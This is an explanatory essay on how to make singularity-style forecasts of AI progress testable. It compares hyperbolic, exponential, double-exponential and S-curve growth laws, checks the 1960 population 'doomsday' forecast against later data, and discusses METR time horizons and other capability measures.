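# How to test and revise a singularity-style forecast of AI progress

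## What a singularity-style forecast says and which curves compete with it

A singularity-style forecast is a prediction that AI progress will keep speeding up because each advance makes the next one come sooner. It can be drawn as a hyperbolic or a double-exponential curve. In both, the quantity doubles at ever shorter intervals, but the hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a definite date, while the double-exponential curve is finite at every date. The competing curves are the plain exponential, where the quantity doubles at regular intervals, and the S-curve, where growth slows as it nears a ceiling.

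The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops having a finite value. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traces the word's technological use to a remark by John von Neumann in the 1950s. In the 1960s I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design their own successors, and in 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented a paper on the coming singularity. Data can count against a singularity forecast only if it specifies a quantity to measure and a formula for how that quantity grows.

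For AI, four quantities matter most. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and it grows when models reach the same performance with less compute.

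### The growth law and its relatives

Let y stand for any quantity that grows. A convenient general law, in the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. So B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on y, and s scales the rate.

When B = 0, there is no such feedback. The growth rate is s at every level of y, so growth is exponential: y = y0·e^(st), where y0 is the starting value.

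With B above 0 the solution is y = (sB·(tc − t))^(−1/B). This is a hyperbola of the form C/(tc − t)^q, with q = 1/B, and it reaches infinity at the critical date tc. Counting time from the start, tc = y0^(−B)/(sB). There is no threshold that B has to pass. As Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out, a growth rate that rises with any positive power of the level, however small, leads to an infinity in finite time. Cutting B to a hundredth, with s unchanged and y counted in units of its starting value, only puts the infinity a hundred times further off. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of models: even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. (With B below 0 the growth rate falls as y rises, and y grows only as a power of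 time.)

The double exponential lies between the exponential and the hyperbola. Its logarithm grows exponentially, ln y = A·e^(kt), so its growth rate is k·ln y. This rate rises more slowly than any positive power of y, slowly enough that y stays finite at all times. A small modelling decision can determine whether a model produces a double exponential or a hyperbola. Roodman gives an example from economic history, a 1988 model by Lee in which population and technology drive each other. Lee's model produces double exponentials and no singularity, but Kremer's 1993 reworking of it made a singularity possible again.

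The logistic, or S-curve, follows dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. Its growth rate starts near r and falls linearly to zero as y approaches K. Johansen and Sornette start from the logistic but let the ceiling rise with y, because better technology lets the same planet feed more people. If the ceiling rises faster than y, the limit drops out of the equation and leaves a hyperbola, the curve that produces a singularity. Much of the dispute between people who expect a plateau and people who expect a singularity is therefore about whether the limits rise fast enough. Kurzweil similarly argues that each technological paradigm follows an S-curve and that the next paradigm takes over before overall progress flattens.

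### Two signatures

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives two natural ways to state the speed of an exponential, as a growth rate or as a doubling time. Both help tell the four curves apart because each curve produces a different pattern in them.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate as the level rises | Successive doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y0·e^(st) | constant | equal |
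| Hyperbola | C/(tc − t)^q | rises as y^(1/q) | shrink by the constant factor 2^(−1/q) |
| Double exponential | exp(A·e^(kt)) | rises as ln y | shrink roughly as 1/n |
| Logistic | K/(1 + b·e^(−rt)) | falls as 1 − y/K | lengthen; no full doubling remains above K/2 |

The last column is easiest to understand using the doubling ratio, which is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before. An exponential has a ratio of 1. A hyperbola doubles whenever the time left until tc shrinks by the factor 2^(−1/q), so every doubling uses up the same fraction of the remaining time, and the ratio is a constant below 1. The lengths then form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit before tc.

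For a double exponential, the doubling that begins at y = 2^n takes a time of about 1/(kn). The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is also below 1, but it rises towards 1 as n grows. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time.

Suppose now that a model's time horizon takes 4 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings last 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months, and so on, and together they take

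4 + 4·0.9 + 4·0.9² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

After n doublings the horizon is 2^n times its starting value and the time left is 40·0.9^n months. Eliminating n gives

horizon = starting value × (40/months left)^q, with q = ln 2/(−ln 0.9) ≈ 6.6.

The rule "each doubling takes 10% less time" describes a hyperbola with B of about 0.15. The table below compares it with three other curves. The exponential doubles every 4 months throughout. The double exponential matches the hyperbola's first two doublings, which take 4 and 3.6 months. The logistic starts at the exponential's pace and levels off at 1,000 times the starting value. Entries are multiples of the starting value.

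| Months elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.9 | 8 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 60 | 64 | 270 | 415 |
| 36 | 340 | 512 | 25,000 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 506 | 1,024 | 170,000 | infinite |

Small differences between the curves in the early data lead to enormous differences in the forecast. After one year, the hyperbola and the double exponential differ by about 1% and are only about 30% above the exponential. The logistic is almost indistinguishable from the exponential, even though its growth will eventually stop. Two years later, the hyperbola is about 150 times as high as the double exponential and more than 7,000 times as high as the exponential.

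### Where the forecasts came from

The hyperbola came into forecasting through population growth. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The usual models assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* argued that human beings communicate, so a larger population can form a more effective coalition against nature. It let the growth rate rise as a power of population and fitted the constants by least squares. In the notation used here, the fit gave q = 0.990 ± 0.009 and tc = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, and the curve typically deviated from the data by about 7%. With q so close to 1, the doubling ratio is about one half, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. In 1960, about 66 years before tc, the curve gave a next doubling of about 33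 years, but population growth began to slow about a decade later.

Later authors supplied a mechanism. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, Korotayev describes a feedback loop in which technology limits how many people the earth can feed, and more people means more inventors. If population rises tenfold, ten times as many inventors work from technology that is about ten times as productive, so the yearly addition to population rises a hundredfold. That is the growth law with B = 1. Korotayev also fits a hyperbola with q = 2 to world output from the year 1 to 1973. The fit has an R² of 0.9986 (1 would be perfect), but the date it gives for infinite output, July 2005, was wrong.

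Much the same history can also be modelled without a hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as a series of exponentials, roughly hunting, farming and industry, each growing far faster than the last. A sum of four exponentials missed the paper's 54 data points by 1.8% on average. The best hyperbola missed them by 10% and went infinite in 2004. These figures overstate the exponentials' advantage, because four exponentials have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three. Still, structural breaks are a serious competing explanation for a record that speeds up. A structural break is a one-time jump from one steady growth rate to another, and it does not imply further acceleration.

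The double exponential came from computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that even on a logarithmic scale they curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. His formula for the trend is

log10(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

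On this curve the doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. (The constant −11 means that the growth rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the level, rather than in strict proportion to it.)

In Kurzweil's explanation, knowledge of how to build computers makes them more powerful, and more powerful computers help produce more knowledge. In his equations, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so the loop yields only an ordinary exponential. He gets faster growth by also assuming that spending on computation grows exponentially. Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to spending times power, and the result is a double exponential. (His printed solution reduces to an exponent in t², which is a slower curve, but the formula he matched to the data is a double exponential.) Whether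 a feedback loop produces a singularity therefore depends on how strong the loop is and on what else is growing alongside it.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already written down a stronger loop for AI. He let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at a steady rate R adds artificial scientists, dc/dt = R·x, and the scientists improve the computers, d(ln x)/dt = A·c. He set A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

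dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth rate is proportional to c², the same B = 1 as in the population models. If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices buys the equivalent of the whole human community, c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

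Recent forecasts apply the same mathematics directly to measured capability. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, came with a timelines model in April 2025. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that the simpler of the model's methods extends METR's time-horizon trend to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The model gave substantial probability to superexponential growth (growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking), which it represented by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. This produces the same kind of hyperbola as in the worked example, though the AI 2027 model had its own starting values.

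### What an infinity in the model means

No world population or stock of computers will ever be infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as mathematical idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. It wobbles faster and faster, and the idealised equations allow infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but friction and air drag eventually stop the coin. The equations describe most of the motion well and fail close to the critical moment. Solomonoff also read the infinities in his own equations as signs that the equations cease to be valid. His more modest practical forecast was that the scientific community would become at least 100 times as large within about 11 years of machines matching the human one.

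The critical date is therefore best read as the latest date at which the model can still hold, and the model will usually fail earlier. In the 40-month example, every doubling takes a tenth of the time left, so five months before the critical date the horizon would have to double in about two weeks, which is less time than developers need to train and test a new frontier model. Something outside the equation has to change the trend by then, but the equation doesn't specify what. Roodman allows for either a great increase in output that stops short of infinity, with AI as the most likely cause, or a collapse. Kurzweil's Singularity doesn't need this interpretation, because on his account growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to an unaided human observer.

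The time horizon is a special case because it can become infinite by definition, without any physical quantity doing so. A model that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon. Forecasters take this possibility seriously. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with the AI 2027 author Eli Lifland, has a segment on when time horizons go infinite. An infinite horizon would mean that the metric could no longer measure further improvement, and would not by itself imply unlimited intelligence or an unlimited pace of research.

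Reading a predicted infinity as a change of regime is sensible physics, but it makes a forecast harder to test. Johansen and Sornette put the critical date for population and world output at 2052 ± 10 years. When they wrote, the growth rate of world population had already been falling for three decades, and they took this as a sign that the transition had begun, some 80 years before the critical date. Under that interpretation, both continued acceleration and an early slowdown are consistent with the model.

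## How to state the forecast so that it can fail

A singularity forecast becomes testable once the forecaster writes down, before the new data arrive, which results would count as failure. The 1960 population forecast is a useful example because it gave a specific date, 13 November 2026, and can now be compared with 66 years of population figures.

### What to write down

In the earlier worked example, the time horizon follows a hyperbola, doubling in 4 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. A testable forecast based on this curve could be that METR's 50% time horizon for the best publicly released model, measured on a named version of METR's task suite, will be 10.4 times its present value in 12 months and 415 times in 24 months, each within a factor of 2. The forecast applies as long as no halt stops developers from training new models. It fails if either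 measurement falls outside its range.

Most of those words rule out an excuse. The version of the task suite matters because statisticians revise their series. The United Nations is on the twenty-eighth edition of its population estimates, and on today's figures the 1960 formula was already about 6% too low for 1958, before the forecast began. The factor of 2 sets the size of the allowed error and makes it proportional, so it is equally strict at every level. An allowance of, say, ten hours either way would be far too loose for a short horizon and far too strict for a long one.

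The allowed error also determines which curves the test can tell apart. An exponential with the same starting pace reaches 8 times the present value after a year, which is within the hyperbola's range of 5.2 to 20.8. After two years it reaches 64, far below the range's lower end of about 208, so a trend that stayed exponential would refute the forecast. If the allowed error were a factor of 10, the lower end would drop to 41.5 and the exponential would fall within the range. The double exponential from the same example reaches 270 after two years, which is within even the narrower range, so distinguishing it from the hyperbola takes a third year.

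The choice of curve needs a reason that doesn't assume the conclusion. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fits a hyperbola to several AI series on the grounds that a singularity needs a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This fit can estimate when a singularity would occur, but it isn't evidence that one will, because the procedure only considers curves that reach infinity at a finite date.

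Intervals around the parameters have the same weakness. Roodman's preferred fit to world output has a median explosion year of 2047 and a probability of roughly 10^−69 that no explosion ever comes. Nobody should be that sure about the world economy. The figure assumes that the growth law is right and stays right, which is the assumption that needs testing. Roodman's treatment of errors is more useful. He adds a random shock to growth at every moment, so the model yields a full probability distribution for each future date. The 1960 forecast included no estimate of how far future values might stray from its predictions.

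### Date, curve and feedback

A critical date depends on a curve, and usually also on a claim about feedback. The date, the curve and the feedback claim can each be wrong even if the others are right, so the forecaster should state a separate test for each.

The date is the most fragile part of the forecast. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 model, lets readers move the date of infinite population to about 2100 and raise the exponent q to 1.17, and the curve still follows the plotted population levels reasonably well. The new date is 73 years later than the 1960 one, a shift of 13 times the stated margin of 5.5 years. The exponent differs from its 1960 value by 20 times its margin of 0.009. Roodman guesses that the three researchers settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants with the date held fixed. That would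 explain the exponent's small margin, because a margin estimated this way leaves out the uncertainty about the date.

A curve can also hold for reasons unrelated to the feedback. If spending on AI rises faster and faster, time horizons may follow a hyperbola for some years even if AI contributes nothing to its own development. The curve can also fail when the feedback is real but too weak to offset whatever is slowing progress. So a forecaster who believes that AI speeds up AI research has to name an observation about research itself that would test this, because the shape of the capability curve can't settle it.

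### The 1960 forecast against the record

Von Foerster and his colleagues put world population at

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The growth rate follows directly as 0.99/(2026.87 − t) per year, so it doubles every time the remaining time halves. The table compares both with the UN's mid-year estimates, as Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) lists them. The UN figures for 2026 are projections.

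| Year | Formula (billions) | UN (billions) | Formula relative to UN | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | −7% | 1.49% | 1.58% |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | −11% | 1.76% | 2.06% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | −10% | 2.14% | 1.80% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | −4% | 2.72% | 1.76% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | +14% | 3.75% | 1.35% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | +60% | 6.05% | 1.27% |
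| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 times | 15.5% | 0.90% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | 58 times | 268% | 0.83% |

The forecast predicted the level of population well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who finds that the hyperbola consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Harold Dorn had predicted in *Science* in 1962 that events would prove the forecast wrong in record time (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026).

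The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier. In the UN series it peaked at 2.28% in 1963, a year after Dorn's remark, and the formula's rate overtook it in 1974. FRED's *Population Growth for World*, which carries the World Bank's estimates, has no sharp peak. Its rates stay near 2.1% until 1971, so someone watching that series would have noticed the downturn later. The formula's rate still overtakes the observed one in 1975, and the gap keeps widening afterwards.

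The levels crossed about two decades later, between mid-1993 and mid-1994. By 1974 population was 12% above the curve, and it took twenty years of growth slower than the curve's to erase that lead. During those years, anyone who checked only the level had reason to feel reassured. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists a piece he published in *Science* in September 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still 7% above the curve then, but it was growing at 1.84% a year while the curve was rising at 2.5%.

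If the three researchers had promised in 1960 to withdraw the curve once it missed the level by more than 14%, twice their typical deviation, they would have had to do so in 2001. If they had instead promised to withdraw it once growth over a whole decade was slower than in the decade before, they would have had to do so in 1980. Growth averaged 2.03% a year in the 1960s and 1.85% in the 1970s, while the formula predicted a rise from 1.6% to 1.9%. Both rules benefit from hindsight, but the second follows from the formula itself, since a hyperbola's growth rate has to rise in every decade. The predicted date is the slowest test, because its margin of 5.5 years means that it doesn't formally fail until the middle of 2032.

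Growth rates also rule out the later date of 2100. That curve requires growth to rise from about 0.8% in 1960 to 1.6% in 2026, but actual growth fell from about 1.6% to about 0.8%.

As a check, the 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors are measured from the date that the paper itself had fitted, so at best they show that the estimates had been converging. They could not establish that an infinity, or any other event, would occur then.

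One of the two links in the feedback between population and technology eventually failed. More people still led to better technology, and Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) points out that von Foerster was right to assume that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. But better technology stopped leading to faster population growth as fertility fell. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives several reasons for the fall, including contraception, women's education and employment, and the growth of cities. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". A forecaster who had written down each link separately would have known in the 1970s which one to watch.

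Population suits this method unusually well because the UN can measure it to within a few per cent. Calculating a growth rate amplifies measurement error. If each time-horizon estimate has an error of about 30%, a growth rate calculated from two estimates a year apart is uncertain by about 0.4 per year, a fifth of the 2.1 per year that corresponds to doubling every 4 months. The test still gives an answer sooner than waiting for the predicted date, but the forecaster has to average over a long enough period and specify its length beforehand.

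### When there is no date to miss

A double exponential never becomes infinite at a finite date, so the forecast can be tested only by its rising growth rate. That rate is k·ln y, where y is the horizon, so it depends on the unit of measurement. For a horizon of one hour, ln y is 4.1 if y is in minutes but 0 if y is in hours, which gives a growth rate of zero. The forecaster must either fix the unit or, as Kurzweil did, add a constant to the logarithm, which is one more parameter to estimate.

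With the unit fixed at minutes, ln y doubles from 4.1 to 8.2 as the horizon grows from one hour to 60 hours, so under the double exponential the doubling time has to halve. If it stays the same, the double exponential has failed over that range. A forecaster also has to state the smallest acceptable k. Otherwise, they could lower k after each disappointment until the curve is indistinguishable from an exponential, without ever admitting an error.

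A short run of rising growth rates is weak evidence for a singularity-style forecast. In FRED's series, world population growth rose from 0.83% in 2021 to 0.96% in 2024, but that doesn't show that population has returned to hyperbolic growth.

### A model with more ways to fail

Didier Sornette, the physicist whose work with Johansen on population appeared earlier, has long worked with a more demanding formula, the log-periodic power law singularity model. He developed it for financial bubbles, where y is the price of an asset:

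ln y = a − b·(tc − t)^m + d·(tc − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(tc − t) − φ)

The second term makes growth accelerate towards tc. The third adds oscillations that speed up as tc approaches. Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* (2026) proposed applying the model to METR's time horizons because anyone who uses it has to commit to several claims at once. They must give a range of dates for tc, and the model fails if that range passes without a change of regime. The exponent m must lie between 0 and 1. The data must also show the oscillations, with a frequency ω that Sornette found to be around 6 to 8 in financial crashes.

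The exponent m determines how the curve behaves near tc. Without the oscillations, the growth rate is b·m·(tc − t)^(m−1). At m = 1 this is constant, so growth is exponential. For m between 0 and 1, the growth rate becomes infinite at tc, but y stays finite. As m approaches 0 with b·m held constant, the curve becomes an ordinary hyperbola, and y becomes infinite too. For m above 1, the growth rate falls to zero as t approaches tc. Runchey would count any m outside the range from 0 to 1 against the hypothesis. That makes sense for values above 1, but a negative m would mean an even stronger singularity, so a forecaster should list that outcome separately. Runchey also describes tc as the date when the horizon stops being a finite, meaningful number, but this doesn't follow from the formula for the values of m he accepts.

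The oscillations give the most specific prediction. Each cycle divides the remaining time by e^(2π/ω), so with ω between 6 and 8, 35% to 46% of the time left at the start of a cycle remains at its end. If ω is 7 and progress stalls 48 months before tc, it should stall again about 20 months before and then 8 months before. Runchey suggests a mechanism by analogy with markets, where traders alternate between imitating and trying to anticipate one another. On this account, AI companies alternate between racing to release models and pausing for safety reviews, training runs and fundraising. Evenly spaced release cycles would count against the idea.

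The formula has seven parameters (a, b, d, tc, m, ω and φ), and Runchey concedes that METR's record is too short to estimate them with confidence intervals. If the record runs from the start of 2019 to the start of 2026 and tc falls at the start of 2030, the time remaining until tc shrinks from 11 years to 4 during the record. That is enough for roughly 1.0 to 1.3 oscillations, and a single oscillation in a noisy series could have many causes.

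Runchey's public commitment is exemplary apart from a weakness in its rejection rule. If a competent analyst fits the formula to METR's data within twelve months and finds m outside the range, or finds no significant oscillation, he will state in writing that the hypothesis is ruled out for time horizons. If m lies within the range, the oscillation is significant and the dates hold up on new data, he will treat the hypothesis as viable. But a record that covers only about one cycle will probably show no significant oscillation even if the hypothesis is true. A fair rejection rule would apply only once the record covers several cycles.

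### Training pauses and other exceptions

Almost every forecast needs some condition, but the condition can make the forecast impossible to fail. The 1960 paper predicted an infinite population on the named date if population kept growing as it had for two millennia. Any departure from that curve breaks the condition and so excuses the miss. The paper also urged governments to halve the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to The Week. An admirer could therefore say that the forecast missed because the warning was heeded. To make the claim testable, the paper would have had to describe in advance what growth without deliberate control looks like and how to recognise it.

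The training pauses of 2026 raise the same problem for AI. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

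The August pauses could excuse only a very small slowdown. A hyperbola's growth rate depends on the level reached, not the date, so a complete halt delays the rest of the curve, including the critical date, by the length of the halt. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, a two-week halt leaves it about 8% below where it would have been, and a six-week halt about 21% below. Both shortfalls are well within a factor of 2. They are also upper limits, because the companies stopped only part of their training and their competitors could continue. Once training resumes, growth should return to the rate the curve gives for that level, so if growth stays slower than that for a year afterwards, the curve has failed. An open-ended halt could legitimately suspend the forecast, provided the forecaster stated the terms beforehand.

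The companies paused because their systems had become capable enough to cause harm. If progress makes pauses more likely, a forecast that applies only to unhindered progress stops applying just as its predictions become interesting. The population curve had a similar problem, because falling fertility came with the prosperity on which the curve depended. Runchey's version avoids this problem by treating the pauses as part of the predicted oscillation, but it then has to get their timing right.

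If a forecast assumes unhindered progress, a workable rule is to stop its clock during halts in development. A halt counts if it stops the training of a leading developer's most capable models and the developer announces it before the disputed measurement comes out. The forecast dates then move only by the length of the halt. After a total of, say, 90 days of halts, the forecaster declares the conditional forecast untested, which is not the same as correct. The forecaster should also publish a second forecast in ordinary calendar time, with no exceptions, and a probability that the condition will hold. Readers need that probability because a conditional forecast is not very informative about the actual world if its condition has only a 20% chance of holding.

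Forecasters must specify whether the forecast is about the best publicly released model or the best existing one, because the two differ when a company finishes a better model and withholds it.

Sornette argues that the largest events in many systems, which he calls dragon-kings, arise from mechanisms of their own and don't lie on the curve that smaller events follow. Runchey infers that transformative AI might come from a mechanism absent from the present trend. It may, but someone who turns to this idea after the curve has failed is making a new forecast. That forecast needs its own measurable precursors, and any credit earned by the old one doesn't carry over.

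### Failure conditions for each curve

Forecasts of a plateau also need to be stated so that they can fail. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects S-curve forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, including repeated forecasts of solar power deployment and a fit to METR's data from early 2026. It argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should give an explicit model of what drives the trend or, failing that, use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a seven-year-old trend, this gives a 22% chance of an end within two years. A plateau forecast can fail quickly if it includes a ceiling, because the trend may soon exceed it. Without a ceiling, the forecaster can keep postponing the plateau.

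Runchey similarly argues that METR hasn't said what observation would make it abandon its exponential trend. Such an observation is easy to specify, because an exponential has a constant doubling time.

The table gives a failure condition for each curve, including the series of exponentials separated by structural breaks. The forecaster has to replace "clearly" and "several" in these conditions with numbers based on the measurement error of the chosen quantity.

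| Curve | State in advance | Reject it if |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doubling time, with an interval | The doubling ratio stays clearly above or below 1 over several doublings |
| Hyperbola | tc and q, with intervals | The growth rate stops rising as the level rises, or the doubling ratio drifts up to 1; at the latest, the interval for tc ends with the quantity still finite |
| Double exponential | Unit of measurement, A, and a smallest acceptable k | The growth rate stops rising with the logarithm of the level, or the doubling ratio stays constant clearly below 1, which favours the hyperbola |
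| Logistic | Ceiling K, with an upper limit | A measurement clearly exceeds the upper limit, or the growth rate has not fallen to half its early value when the level reaches K/2 |
| Series of exponentials | Number of breaks allowed, and the smallest jump that counts as one | The growth rate keeps climbing between breaks, or the fit needs more breaks than allowed |
| Log-periodic power law | Ranges for tc, m and ω, and a definition of the regime change | m is clearly 1 or more, several cycles' worth of data contain no oscillation at the stated frequency, or the range for tc passes without the defined change |

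## Which capability measures can carry the test

The failure conditions for the rival curves refer to levels, growth rates and doubling ratios, so the test needs a measure that can track all three. The measure must have no ceiling within the range under test, and equal steps on its scale must mean something definite. Its error must be known and small compared with the gap between the curves. Its makers must keep the tasks the same between readings or re-measure older models when the tasks change. No existing measure of AI capability meets all these conditions. METR's time horizon comes closest, for tasks between a few minutes and about 16 hours long.

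### The same progress on three scales

Suppose a model works through long jobs in small steps and gets 95% of the steps right, and this share rises by one percentage point each quarter. The share of correct steps then grows in a straight line, while the average number of steps per error follows a hyperbola with q = 1. If each extra point also goes with tasks twice as long, task length grows exponentially.

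| Quarter | Steps right | Steps per error | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 96% | 25 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 97% | 33 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 98% | 50 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 99% | 100 | 16 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | 32 hours |

All three columns describe the same improvement, so we can determine whether progress is hyperbolic only for a specific measure, not for "capability" in general.

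Multiplying every value by a constant, or raising it to a fixed power, does not change the type of curve. An exponential stays exponential, and a hyperbola keeps its critical date, although raising it to a power changes its exponent q. Taking the logarithm of each value, or replacing it with its distance from a maximum, does change the type.

The two best-known measures of AI progress, Epoch's ECI and METR's time horizon, use different scales, so a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential on METR's can describe the same progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured.

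Other measures differ more. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, taken after its initial training. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR's time horizon rose roughly a hundredfold between the same two models. The two measures differ because most of the gains came from later stages of training, after perplexity is measured. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a forecaster who had chosen it would have seen a long standstill followed by a jump.

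Nothing fixes what counts as an equal step in skill, so one could conclude that no capability scale is natural and that talk of acceleration is therefore meaningless. Taking a scale literally also gives odd results. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, at 719. In minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier progress combined.

This is a good reason to distrust claims about capability in the abstract, but a forecast on a named scale is still testable. METR's time horizon on a stated task suite can be checked against the predicted range on the stated date. The only restrictions are that the forecaster can't switch scales afterwards or treat a result about software tasks as a result about intelligence.

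Agreement between scales is weaker support than it seems if the scales draw on similar tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, but notes that they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measure uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The professionals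 start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

METR then gives each task to the model six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write that curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. If a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, the odds are 4 and 1/4, which fit b = 1 and a horizon of two hours. Its 80% horizon is half an hour.

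Even near a model's 50% time horizon, its success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time and another third never, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table shows METR's estimates of the frontier up to spring 2026. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports most of them.

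| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

The confidence intervals for frontier models are wide. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval is 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. In the earlier worked example, the hyperbola is 6.5 times as high as the exponential after two years, so an interval that wide could contain both.

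On 20 November 2026 METR published an updated suite with far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That would put the frontier near 40 hours, but the figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks.

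### Where the time horizon is weak

METR can locate the 50% point only if the suite contains tasks on both sides of it. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to limit the estimate from above. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Even in the middle range of one to four hours, which frontier models crossed in 2025, the original suite had only 14 tasks.

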